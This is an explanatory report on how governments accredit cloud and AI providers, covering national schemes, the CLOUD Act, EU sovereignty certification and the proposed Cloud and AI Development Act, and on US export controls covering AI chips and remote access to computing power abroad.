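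A foreign company with a US defence contract might be able to use a restricted service for that work, but normally not for the rest of its business, because DISA generally limits contractors' access to what the contract requires. A British arms manufacturer, for instance, would need a different service for its work for the UK's defence ministry.

An allied government can instead pay an American company to build it a separate cloud. In 2024, Australia commissioned AWS to build a top-secret cloud for its defence and intelligence agencies. The government can then set its own rules on location and staff, but it has to persuade AI companies to supply their models and pay for the infrastructure, which few smaller countries could afford.

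Most foreign ministries will therefore use a commercial service, which the Pentagon's rules on nationality and escorts won't cover. Ministries should ask who maintains the system and from which countries. Even some American officials did not know this about their own services. Microsoft confirmed to ProPublica that it had used a similar escort arrangement in its Government Community Cloud, which surprised some former officials.

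## How other governments accredit cloud and AI providers

Many governments run their own accreditation schemes because FedRAMP and the Pentagon's rules may not cover the services their ministries buy. Some schemes mainly test how well a provider protects data, while others also set conditions on who owns the provider, where its machines are and which country's authorities can give it orders. An American company with excellent security can therefore satisfy Germany's scheme but be ineligible for France's.

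### Schemes that test security practice

Germany, Australia, Japan and the UK all concentrate on security practice, but they leave the final decision to different people.

| Scheme | Who assesses | Who decides | Does it bind public buyers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C5 (Germany) | An auditor hired by the provider | The customer, after reading the report | Yes for federal agencies, and by law for most patient data in the cloud |
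| IRAP (Australia) | A private assessor endorsed by the government | Each agency | Partly: agencies must authorise their own systems and normally rely on an IRAP report |
| ISMAP (Japan) | A registered audit firm | A central committee, which keeps a list | In principle, ministries must buy from the list |
| Cloud security principles (UK) | Often nobody independent | Each department | No |

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security publishes C5, a catalogue of more than 100 cloud security criteria. A "Type 1" report covers whether a provider had suitable controls on a given date, and a "Type 2" report covers whether they worked over a period of months. Both are audit reports, not certificates, and an auditor can issue one that lists failed controls. A hospital that checks only whether a report exists may therefore miss those failures.

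C5 also requires providers to disclose where they process data, which country's law applies to them and how they handle requests from investigators, but no answer disqualifies them. German health law restricts where patient data can be processed and, since July 2024, has generally required a C5 report as well.

In Australia, the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence and cyber security agency, endorses assessors through the Infosec Registered Assessors Program (IRAP). They check a service against the government's Information Security Manual, often for use at PROTECTED, the level below SECRET. Assessors report what works and what doesn't but do not certify the service, although companies like to advertise that they are "IRAP certified". Since the directorate closed its list of certified clouds in 2020, each agency has had to read the reports and accept the risk itself. A separate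 programme, the Hosting Certification Framework, covers ownership, so a company that wants to host sensitive government data may need more than a good IRAP report.

Japan's ISMAP is closer to FedRAMP because ministries can look up a service on a central list. Its controls come mainly from ISO standards, with some from NIST's SP 800-53. Providers must supply information about the risk that foreign law could expose government data, and the ministry buying the service weighs that risk. A lighter version covers software for less sensitive work.

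The UK's NCSC has written 14 cloud security principles, which cover matters such as separation between customers, staff screening and the legal jurisdiction in which data is held. A supplier can support its account of how it meets them with an independent test or simply give its own word. The government stopped accrediting services centrally for its cloud marketplace in 2014. This gives departments with good security staff more flexibility, but those without such staff have to trust the supplier.

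### The worry about American law

Good security practice does not protect data from a lawful order to the company that holds it. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires providers under American jurisdiction to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control", even if the data is stored abroad. Congress passed it while Microsoft was fighting a warrant for emails on a server in Dublin. Microsoft had argued that American warrants did not reach Ireland, and the act established that they could.

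To obtain data held on foreign servers under the US CLOUD Act, investigators need a legal order in a criminal case, normally a judge's warrant for the content of messages. A provider can challenge the order in some circumstances, especially where the customer's country has an agreement with the United States, as the UK and Australia do. The act doesn't require companies to be able to decrypt what they store. Some European governments worry more about the separate powers of US intelligence agencies.

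A legal opinion that Germany's interior ministry commissioned from the University of Cologne concluded that the duty to disclose covers data in EU data centres, according to *Cloud* (2026), an article in the German outlet Digital Magazin. In June 2025 the legal director of Microsoft France told the French Senate that he could not guarantee that data on French citizens would never go to American authorities without French consent, but he added that this had never happened. The lack of known cases is somewhat reassuring, though an order can bar the provider from telling the customer.

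European officials also worry that Washington could force a company to stop providing a service. Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026) quotes Reinier van Lanschot, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, warning that "someone else can switch it off". A US order took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026, so the risk is hard to dismiss as hypothetical. Encryption that can keep a foreign court from reading a file would not prevent such a shutdown.

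### SecNumCloud's ownership and immunity rules

France accredits cloud providers through SecNumCloud, a qualification granted by its national cyber security agency, ANSSI. Version 3.2 of the requirements, ANSSI's *Prestataires de services d’informatique en nuage (SecNumCloud)* (2022), includes many ordinary security measures. For example, a provider must have an approved firm audit it at least once a year, and the audit programme must include attempts to break into any administration interfaces that face the internet. The unusual part is section 19.6, which covers protection from non-European law.

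The provider must have its registered office, central administration and main establishment in the EU. A shareholder based outside the EU may hold at most 24 percent of the capital or votes, and all such shareholders together at most 39 percent. These shareholders may not have a veto or the right to appoint most of the board.

Two American investors with 19 percent each would therefore be acceptable, because together they hold 38 percent. Three with 15 percent each would not, because together they hold 45 percent, even though each is well under the individual limit. For publicly traded shares, ANSSI counts only holdings large enough that French law requires the owner to declare them, so thousands of small American investors would not breach the limit. A European subsidiary wholly owned by an American company fails, no matter how independent its managers are.

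The provider does not have to be French. For example, a Spanish company with Spanish owners could qualify, as long as it offered its interface and basic support in French.

Besides meeting the ownership rules, the provider must store and process customers' data in the EU and run the service from there. It may provide customer support from outside the EU if it controls and supervises the support staff's access from inside the EU.

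Two further conditions apply to foreign suppliers, and these make it possible to use American technology:

- The supplier must have no technical means of obtaining customers' data. This includes logs, administrators' identities and other technical records that contain information about customers.
- The provider must be able to keep the service going with its own skills or with help available from at least two other companies, unless the supplier is itself qualified.

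Together these rules are meant to make a service "immune" to foreign law. A court in Virginia could order an American software supplier to hand over a French ministry's files, but the supplier would have no way to get them.

European providers are not fully immune from foreign law, because foreign courts sometimes claim power over them too. In September 2025 a court in Ontario ordered OVHcloud, a French company with a Canadian subsidiary, to produce customer data held outside Canada. The CLOUD Act could also reach a European provider with enough business in the United States. Section 19.6 limits foreign ownership of a provider but does not forbid it from owning foreign subsidiaries. ANSSI does require the provider to tell customers, on request, about the risk that non-EU law applies to their data.

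An independent evaluation centre checks providers against the SecNumCloud requirements. LSTI's *SecNumCloud, one of Europe's most demanding security standards* describes a grid that lists every requirement and the minimum checks for each. ANSSI then grants or refuses the qualification. Government policy requires French administrations to use qualified services for sensitive data, according to ANSSI's brochure for providers, *SecNumCloud fournisseurs service cloud*. Private companies can choose whether to use them.

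Qualified providers may also sell unqualified services, so ANSSI tells customers to require the provider to state in writing that the service they are buying is qualified. If the provider loses the qualification, the customer can leave without penalty. The qualification does not permit a provider to hold classified defence information.

### How S3NS qualified with Google's technology

S3NS is a joint venture between Google Cloud and the French defence and technology company Thales, which is the majority shareholder. ANSSI qualified S3NS's cloud on 17 December 2025. The company had to meet 276 requirements in 15 areas, according to *S3NS & Sovereignty* (Patience, 2026).

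Google supplies the software and S3NS runs it. The SecNumCloud qualification covers more than twenty services, from basic computing and storage to tools for building applications. In Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification*, the company's security director describes a strict separation of systems and says that no one had previously operated a Google Cloud region autonomously. According to Google Cloud, the partner in this kind of arrangement bills the customer, whose consumption is not visible in Google's console.

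This arrangement addresses the CLOUD Act concern quite well, because Google's staff cannot access the files an American investigator might request from Google. Thales controls the company, and Google's share is capped at 24 percent.

The arrangement does less to remove dependence on Google. S3NS needs Google's software updates, including security fixes. If the US government banned Google from supplying them, S3NS could keep running its existing version, but that version would become less secure as attackers found flaws in it. ANSSI requires a provider to be able to maintain the service but does not specify how long it must be able to do so on its own. A cloud built by European engineers would be less affected by such a ban, though it would probably still contain American chips and a good deal of American code.

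The French companies Orange and Capgemini created Bleu to run Microsoft's cloud in a similar way. Google and Thales have announced a German version of their partnership.

### Other replies from American providers

Many American companies would rather keep control of their clouds and reassure customers in other ways, often by letting them hold their own encryption keys. If a bank keeps the key on its own premises, a provider that receives an American order for the bank's records can hand over only encrypted data.

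As with the keys the Pentagon holds, this protects stored files better than live conversations with an AI model, because the customer must release the key or the decrypted text to the provider's machines whenever it asks a question. Confidential computing can reduce that exposure, within the limits of today's chips.

AWS went further and opened a separate European Sovereign Cloud in Germany in January 2026, run by staff in the EU under a German parent company. It should keep working if its links with the rest of AWS are cut. But Amazon still owns it, so it would fail SecNumCloud's ownership test. Lawyers disagree about how far its separate management would resist an order to Amazon.

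Microsoft promised in April 2025 to challenge in court any order to suspend its European cloud operations, and to keep a backup of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if it lost. The promise cannot override a statute, but it commits the company to a court fight that would give customers time to move.

### South Korea's three tiers

South Korea restricted foreign clouds for years without an ownership cap. Its Cloud Security Assurance Program (CSAP) required providers to keep public-sector systems in the country, on hardware physically separate from that used by other customers. The big American companies run the same shared systems worldwide and did not want to build separate ones for Korea.

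In 2023 the government divided the scheme into three tiers:

| Tier | Typical data | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Public data without personal information | Software separation is enough |
| Middle | Non-public working documents | Physical |
| High | Sensitive information and important internal government systems | Physical |

The Korea Internet & Security Agency assesses and certifies cloud services. Public bodies are expected to use certified services, and the National Intelligence Service has some influence over what those bodies connect to. Data must stay in Korea at every certification tier.

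Microsoft obtained a Low certificate under South Korea's cloud security scheme in December 2024, and Google and AWS followed in early 2025. The certificate covers only the least sensitive government work. A Korean ministry that wants an assistant to summarise internal memos would normally need a service certified at the Middle level, where the requirements favour domestic companies. American trade officials have long complained about this.

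Physical separation protects customers from flaws in shared software, and the Pentagon requires it at Impact Level 5. Korea required it for much less sensitive data, which makes its rule harder to justify on security grounds alone.

### The dispute over an EU-wide certificate

A provider that wants public-sector customers across the EU may have to satisfy several national schemes. The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 was supposed to help by creating voluntary certificates that every member state would recognise. The Commission asked the EU's cyber security agency, ENISA, to write a certification scheme for cloud services, known as EUCS, and ENISA published a draft in December 2020.

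France wanted the top level of EUCS to include rules like those in SecNumCloud. Later drafts would have required providers at that level to be headquartered in the EU and free of foreign control. The Netherlands, Sweden, Ireland and several other countries objected, partly because their public bodies and companies relied heavily on American clouds.

Both sides had a reasonable case. In *EUCS and the Future of Cloud Certification*, Eurosmart, a trade association for the digital security industry, argues that an adequate scheme needs a "High+" level with non-technical requirements. Technical security is only part of the answer if an outside government can demand the data. Opponents argue that a cyber security certificate should measure only cyber security, and that a rule about shareholders would let a mediocre European provider hold a certificate that a better-defended American one could not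 get. The dispute was partly over whether one certificate should cover both technical security and exposure to outside governments.

A 2024 draft of the European cybersecurity certification scheme dropped the sovereignty clauses, but the argument continued. Agence Europe's *Adoption of European cybersecurity certification scheme remains uncertain* reported that the scheme came off the agenda of an expert meeting on 18 June and that its adoption was far from certain.

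The Commission tried to break the deadlock on 20 January 2026 by proposing a revised Cybersecurity Act (CSA2). Certificates would cover only technical criteria, not sovereignty requirements, according to Clifford Chance's *EU cyber reforms proposed including overhauled Cybersecurity Act* (2026). Other laws would deal with foreign control. In its *Cybersecurity package questions answers*, the Commission expected this division to let work on EUCS resume. A final draft was still pending in February, according to Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 Changes to the EU cybersecurity certification framework* (2026), and the scheme apparently remained unfinished in late 2026.

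CSA2 is also still a proposal. Under the Commission's draft, the EU could name countries that pose cyber security concerns and then list high-risk suppliers connected with them. Charalambous and Michael (2026) explain in *The spotlight on suppliers* that listed suppliers could not obtain European certificates. Some companies would therefore be denied a certificate meant to be purely technical because they are under foreign control.

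The EU weakened that part in late November by removing the power to name whole countries, according to Clubic's *L’UE renonce à désigner la Chine comme menace cyber* (2026), which attributes the change mainly to fear of Chinese trade retaliation. Officials would have to judge suppliers case by case. A Dutch liberal in the European Parliament called the change unacceptable, so it may not be final.

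### How the Commission scores sovereignty

The Commission bought a "sovereign cloud" for itself without waiting for these laws. A sovereign cloud is one over which foreign governments and companies have little control. The Commission wrote a Cloud Sovereignty Framework for the tender and awarded contracts worth €180 million to four groups of providers in April 2026. The framework binds bidders in that tender, and other public bodies can reuse it.

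The Brussels Times' *EU's €180m cloud contract sparks scrutiny over sovereignty scoring system* explains that bidders receive two scores, one of which, the Sovereignty Effectiveness Assurance Level (SEAL), works as a threshold. Raconteur's *EU restricts US cloud services plan* describes the main levels. A SEAL-2 service complies with EU law but may still depend heavily on foreign companies. SEAL-3 requires an open design and protection from disruption by foreign suppliers. SEAL-4 requires a European supply chain down to the chips.

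The other score combines 48 criteria in eight categories. Under the weights the Commission published in October 2025, supply chain counts for 20 percent. Strategic, operational and technological matters count for 15 percent each. Law and jurisdiction, data and AI, and security and compliance count for 10 percent each, and environmental sustainability counts for 5 percent.

A weighted average can hide a serious weakness. A provider with full marks everywhere except law and jurisdiction, where it got zero, would still score 90 percent. It could be completely exposed to foreign court orders and still outscore a rival with moderate marks throughout. The SEAL threshold is meant to catch this, so a buyer who borrows the framework should not use the average without it.

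Raconteur describes three of the winners (Scaleway, STACKIT and an alliance of Post Telecom and OVHcloud) as purely European, but says the tender also involved a pragmatic compromise. *Cloud* calls the four winning groups predominantly European. SEAL-4 is currently unattainable for AI because no European company makes chips that compete with Nvidia's for training and running frontier models.

### The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

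On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (CADA), which would put four levels of sovereignty into law. The Act would require almost every public body in the EU to buy cloud services that meet one of these levels. An AI assistant delivered over the internet would ordinarily count as a cloud service.

| Level | Main conditions | Can a foreign-controlled provider qualify? | Expected share of public data |
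|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provider, equipment and data in the EU | Yes, with a guarantee about software flaws | 70% |
| 2 | Staff in the EU, a security certificate and audits of foreign code | Yes, if it prevents foreign access and disruption | 20% |
| 3 | Staff with EU citizenship | Only from countries the Commission has approved | 9% |
| 4 | No foreign control over the software's design or maintenance | No | About 1% |

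*Cloud* and Mondaq's *European Commission’s Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* report the shares as the Commission's estimates. If the estimates are right, only about a tenth of public data would require European ownership or a special exemption.

The guarantee at Level 1 could exclude almost all Chinese companies. A foreign-controlled provider must show that its home country does not require it to report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. China has required such reporting since 2021. The United States has no general equivalent, so American companies could probably pass.

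Level 2 would be much harder for them. The provider must show that a foreign state cannot access customers' data, interrupt the service or force the provider to apply foreign sanctions that EU or national law does not recognise. An American company must obey American sanctions and the CLOUD Act. It might satisfy an auditor with local staff, separate systems and keys that only the customer holds, but the case is weaker for an AI service, which reads customers' text, than for a storage service. According to Mondaq, companies with European sovereign structures may reach Level 2 or possibly 3. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, has said that the CLOUD Act makes the stricter requirements "difficult to reach".

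At Level 3, American companies would need the European Commission to approve the United States as a whole. Article 18 lists six conditions for approval, including that the country opens its market to EU cloud companies and has no power to force a provider to cut off service. Events in June 2026 would make it harder to argue that the United States meets the condition on cutting off service. The decision would also be political, and critics of the proposal think the article leaves American companies a way to qualify.

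S3NS might well reach Level 3, since Thales controls it and Google's staff cannot access the service. It would presumably fail Level 4, because Google effectively controls the software's development. The criteria do not cover hardware, so a provider with American chips could reach the top level, which it could not do under SEAL-4.

Two conditions directly affect AI. From Level 2 upwards, a provider may not let foreign companies train or tune AI systems on data generated by use of the service. It must also give auditors a complete inventory of the software involved. It is unclear whether a model's weights would count as software. If they did, no American model could run in a Level 4 service.

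Providers would assess themselves for Level 1. They would pay an independent auditor for the other levels, and recognition by the authority in their home country would be valid throughout the EU. Until EUCS exists, national certification schemes would supply the security certificate. Germany's C5 does not fit this arrangement well because it produces an auditor's report rather than a certificate.

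Each member state would decide which public activities need Levels 2 to 4. *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (Inside Global Tech, 2026), by lawyers at Covington, warns that countries could decide quite differently. Buyers could depart from the rules when no adequate recognised service exists or the cost would be disproportionate. A ministry that needed a frontier model available only from an unrecognised provider might use this exception, but would have to justify it.

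The European Parliament's two lead negotiators want a stricter law. Their draft report, presented on 11 November 2026, is not yet Parliament's position. It calls for accredited auditors and common standards, to stop providers seeking out whichever label is easiest to get. techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs* adds that the negotiators would replace national discretion with a set list of sectors and levels. They would also require private companies in critical sectors such as energy and health to assess whether particular activities need Level 2, 3 or 4.

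Parliament and the member states' governments must both agree before CADA becomes law, and Mondaq gives late 2027 as the target. Governments would then have a year to assess their risks and up to another 12 months to switch clouds if necessary. On that timetable, some ministries would not have to switch until late 2029. In the meantime, national schemes and each buyer's own judgement still apply.

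### Which AI models each scheme lets in

Leading American models usually enter these schemes through a large cloud company, because it already has the assessment. By 2025, AWS, Microsoft and Google all had their main AI services in their C5 and IRAP reports and on Japan's ISMAP list. Buyers can therefore generally use Claude through Amazon Bedrock, OpenAI's models through Microsoft Azure and Gemini through Google's Vertex AI. As under FedRAMP, the assessment covers only the named cloud service. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it was pursuing ISMAP registration.

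The UK has no list of approved services, so a department can use any of these models, or ChatGPT, once it has accepted the risk. In Korea, American clouds hold Low certificates, but these do not automatically cover every AI service they sell, and they exclude non-public documents. Naver, a Korean internet company with its own models and a certified cloud, can qualify for government use much more easily.

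SecNumCloud offers the narrowest choice. Outscale's *SecNumCloud 3.2, the Security Visa from ANSSI* explains that a software company can qualify just its product if the product runs on infrastructure that is already qualified. This suits Mistral, the French AI company, whose models Outscale began to offer in 2024. An American AI company could not use this route to sell its own service, because it would still fail the ownership test. It would need a European operator to run the model.

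S3NS may provide such a route. Thales announced that S3NS would offer Vertex AI from the third quarter of 2026. That would not by itself make Gemini or Claude available, because each model's owner would have to put its weights on machines its own staff cannot access. Google has accepted something similar for customers of its disconnected cloud, where confidential computing helps protect Gemini from the people who run the hardware. Other model owners would have to decide whether to trust Thales with their weights.

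## Security conditions in US export rules for chips abroad

A European cloud provider can meet every ownership rule in SecNumCloud and still depend on American chips for its AI services. The United States can attach conditions to those chips through its Export Administration Regulations, which BIS writes and enforces. The regulations cover advanced chips made in American factories and foreign-made chips that rely on American technology, such as the Nvidia processors that TSMC manufactures in Taiwan.

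The US government has changed its position on security conditions for chip exports several times since 2024. The Biden administration offered easier access to chips for data centres with good security, and planned strict rules on where companies could store the most capable models. The Trump administration dropped those plans and made separate deals with Gulf states. In November 2026 it began to restrict who may rent computing power from data centres abroad.

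### Advance approval for secure data centres

Exporters often have to apply for a separate licence for each sale. Under the validated end user (VEU) programme, BIS instead vets a foreign recipient once and then lets American suppliers ship to it without separate licences. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) opened the programme to data centres on 2 October 2024. This gave operators in countries subject to chip controls a reason to invest in security, because an approved site could get chips sooner.

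BIS wanted high standards of physical and cyber security at data centres that house advanced AI, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. CustomsMobile, a website that republishes US trade regulations, lists some of the conditions. An operator needed a record of meeting physical, cyber and personnel security standards at large data centres, or a credible plan to meet them. It also needed a record or plan for respecting human rights. Neither the operator nor its parent or subsidiary companies could have ties to certain foreign military or intelligence bodies.

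Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that operators might also have to give BIS detailed information about their customers, and that the host country had to assure the US government that the technology would be "safe and secure". BIS could therefore reject a well-guarded site if it objected to the customers or distrusted the host government.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and its control on model weights

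The Biden administration published a much broader rule in January 2025, a week before it left office. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to any country. It also required one for the weights of the most capable closed models, meaning those whose developers keep the weights private.

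BIS thought that every export added some risk of theft, even an export to a buyer in an allied country with strong export controls. But it also thought that foreign companies might find valuable uses for AI that American ones would miss, and that American developers might need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well. It therefore wanted to allow model weights abroad only under "stringent security conditions" and to keep the largest training clusters in low-risk countries.

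Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), a client briefing from the law firm, sets out different terms for three groups of countries:

- The United States and 18 close partners, including the UK, Japan, Germany and Spain, would have had fairly free access to chips.
- Most other countries would each have had a cap of 790 million total processing performance (TPP), BIS's measure of computing power, for 2025 to 2027. That is about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A government that gave suitable security assurances could get its cap raised, at most to double.
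- For China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo, BIS would normally have refused.

Small orders were exempt from most of these requirements. A recipient outside the third group could get up to 26.9 million TPP of chips a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence.

The rule also split the data centre VEU programme in two. Companies based in the favoured countries could apply for "universal" status, which let them build in most of the world, while companies from elsewhere could apply for "national" status, which let them build in one specified country. A company with universal status had to keep at least 75 percent of its advanced AI computing power in the favoured countries and no more than 7 percent in any other single country. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States.

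Approved operators would have had to meet detailed security obligations from 15 January 2026. The cyber security obligations drew on FedRAMP's High baseline, a standard written for US federal data. That standard would have become a condition for private data centres in other countries, even those with no American government customers.

The control on model weights applied to models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations whose weights were not public. It exempted those less capable than the best public models, since a thief would gain little from them. A company could send controlled weights to the favoured countries without a licence if the facility storing them met the security obligations. BIS would normally refuse a licence if the recipient was based anywhere else.

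In the earlier example of the Portuguese hospital, an American model owner could have placed its weights with the Spanish operator once the site was secure enough, because Spain was among the favoured countries. Portugal was not, so BIS would probably have refused to let the same weights go to a Portuguese operator. The hospital could still have used the model over the internet, because the rule controlled where the weights went, not who could send questions to the model.

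None of this took practical effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and trade risks, reports that BIS thought the rule would have stifled innovation and offended dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Nvidia had made similar objections.

The text remained in the regulations for another 18 months. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of the GAO to determine whether the announcement was a rule. Pillsbury thought companies had to judge for themselves how risky it was to ignore the text. A requirement from November 2023 still applied, and BIS addressed questions about it in its May 2026 guidance. The requirement covers chips for companies with Chinese parents, even when the companies themselves are outside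 China.

BIS never enforced the security obligations, so there is no record of how many foreign operators could have met them or whether the obligations would have stopped a theft.

### The deals with the UAE and Saudi Arabia

The Trump administration preferred to negotiate country by country. It signed an AI cooperation framework with the UAE in May 2025. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales to G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and Humain, a state-backed Saudi AI company. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. At about 54,000 TPP per chip, each company's limit was nearly 1.9 billion TPP, more than twice what the Diffusion Rule would ordinarily have allowed a country over three years.

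The department made both approvals conditional on strict security and reporting requirements, but it did not publish the detailed terms. Outsiders therefore cannot compare those terms with FedRAMP's High baseline or tell whether they would protect model weights as well as the chips.

BIS replaced individual licences with a public list for much of the UAE trade in July 2026. Under Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), advanced AI chips bound for the UAE still need a licence unless the recipient and every end user are on the list. It has three parts:

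- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, along with their subsidiaries.
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, whose approval expires on 6 April 2027.

The Emirati companies G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by that date to keep receiving American chips freely, or else apply again. The rule does not specify what becoming a U.S. company would involve. SecNumCloud also imposes a nationality condition, but it requires European ownership, partly to keep American law away from French data.

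Other companies can ask BIS to add them. The commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the national security adviser. The decision depends on US national security and foreign policy interests, including the applicant's ability to comply with export rules and its record. The rule does not list safeguards for the building, but it lets the American companies import some security equipment, such as thermal imaging cameras, without a licence.

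Diplomacy explains much of the UAE's treatment. BIS cited the country's military partnership with the United States, its export controls and its investment in American industry. BIS (2026) added that the UAE had reaffirmed a promise to match its domestic AI investments with investments in the United States. A company's place on the list does not depend on how well its site could survive an attack, although Iranian drones had damaged AWS's data centres in the UAE four months before the announcement. Private agreements may contain stricter conditions than the public rule.

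### Packages under the American AI Exports Program

The Trump administration created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025 to help American companies sell complete AI systems abroad. The program invites groups of companies to propose "full-stack" packages, which must include chips, servers, data storage, cloud services, networking, data systems, AI models, and applications for uses such as health care or farming. Each package must also include measures to secure the models and systems.

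Each group has to name the countries it wants to sell to and explain who will build, own and operate the data centres. Groups whose proposals succeed can get government help, including loans and guarantees, but they still have to comply with export controls, including any licence requirements.

The order sets no minimum level for the security measures, so one group could propose something close to the Diffusion Rule's obligations and another ordinary commercial practice. A ministry that buys a package should therefore check which measures the offer includes and whether they protect its own data or only the supplier's models.

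### Why renting became the main concern

Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but for several years they appeared able to rent them. A National Law Review (2026) article on the new rule reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of advanced AI chips as sales to China fell. Some of those chips probably went on to China illegally. Others stayed in local data centres, where Chinese customers used them over the internet.

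*U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) names Megaspeed, a data centre company with an office in Singapore, as a suspected seller of this kind of access. The new rule came out days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive amid a scandal over an alleged Chinese spy linked to Megaspeed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it was unclear whether Huang had known of the alleged smuggling, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*.

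BIS released the rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the text, an unusual statement because BIS normally writes export controls itself. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale interprets this as a sign of disagreement within the government over whether to issue the rule.

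### When a data centre needs a licence

The new control in the November rule applies to a shipment of chips or servers when all of these conditions hold:

1. The hardware includes advanced AI chips of the kind BIS controls, such as Nvidia's H100 and its successors.
2. It is going to a data centre outside the United States, in any country.
3. The data centre provides, or will provide, computing power to or for companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.
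4. That computing power exceeds 12 million TPP, either at one site or across "linked" sites that work as a single pool.
5. The supplier knows this, or BIS presumes that it knows.

BIS considers applications case by case, and the usual exceptions to licensing do not apply. Under the parent company test, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Paris counts as Chinese. The rule does not cover a data centre in Virginia, because chips that stay in the United States are not exports. The rule would therefore not stop a Chinese company from renting chips there.

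BIS allows one main exception, for systems used only to rank, filter or suggest content or products. A Chinese video app company could rent thousands of chips in Brazil to choose which clip to show next, but not to generate new clips, and the supplier would have to report the arrangement to BIS.

### What 12 million TPP means in chips

TPP combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it works on. An H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, counting each multiplication and each addition separately. BIS's formula multiplies the number of trillions by the number of bits:

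989.5 × 16 = 15,832 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96 chips

A data centre could therefore give restricted customers access to 757 H100s, with a total of 11,984,824 TPP. One more chip would take the total to 12,000,656 and trigger the licence requirement. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a figure of about 750 from the technology news site TechCrunch.

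Newer chips reach the limit much sooner, as these figures from National Law Review show.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units that exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The new threshold is equivalent to 758 H100s. The 95 servers needed to hold them would draw roughly 1 megawatt, whereas BIS had told exporters in its May 2025 guidance to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. The threshold is also less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let one recipient import each year without a licence.

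A company needs far more than 757 H100s to train a frontier model. At 40 percent of their top 16-bit speed, that many chips would take more than ten years to perform the 10^26 operations that the Diffusion Rule used to define the most capable models. A company could use them much more effectively to adapt an existing model or run one for paying users, so the rule restricts ordinary commercial AI as well as the largest training projects.

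The threshold leaves gaps. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s from each of five unconnected operators would have 3,500 chips, apparently without taking any operator over the limit. The chips could not easily work together to train one large model, but they would be practical for answering users' questions. If the company connected the sites to share work, the sites could count as linked, because BIS includes digital links as well as physical ones.

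Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), another law firm's briefing, concludes that the rule also leaves unclear whether operators should add together the computing power they rent to different restricted customers. If an operator rents 400 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese firms, each firm has about 6.3 million TPP, well under the limit, but together they have about 12.7 million. A cautious operator would count the combined total.

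### Checks on customers, and on their customers

BIS expects a chip supplier to find out how the data centre checks its customers, including whether people or companies from restricted countries own or control any of them, directly or indirectly. A supplier cannot protect itself by not asking. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

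The checks extend beyond the data centre's own customers. Holland & Knight quote BIS's explanation that the rule can apply when a customer from an unrestricted country provides models to a Chinese company, trains models for one or takes part in such training. For example, if a London start-up rents chips in Malaysia to adapt a model for a retailer in Shanghai, the Malaysian operator may still need to know about the retailer and measure how much computing power the work uses, even though its own customer is British.

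Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects operators to rewrite contracts so that they can obtain this information. These new terms are probably the rule's most visible effect on customers abroad with no connection to China. A hospital or bank may have to explain who owns it and how it uses the service, and some will not want to give a foreign data centre a list of their own clients.

Nvidia began to tighten its own conditions around the same time. According to Tom's Hardware, it now requires partners to provide at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese customers, and official partners must join its Fleet Intelligence tracking system. A data centre with 10,000 H100s could meet the 51 percent condition and still rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies, more than six times the new threshold for requiring a licence.

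The condition fits BIS's interpretation of the older control from 2023, which covers chips exported "for" a company with a Chinese parent. BIS now says this has always included chips in a third country if such a company remotely uses more than half of the data centre's computing power. That test has no 12 million TPP threshold, so a small site with 100 H100s could violate the older control if it rented 60 of them to a Chinese company.

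### Chips that are already abroad

BIS can require a licence for chips already installed abroad because it treats a change from an allowed use to a prohibited one as a new transfer within the country, even if the chips do not move. If a data centre in Spain buys 2,000 H100s for European customers and later wants to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company, it must get a licence first. The requirement applies to whoever has the chips, including a company that bought them second-hand.

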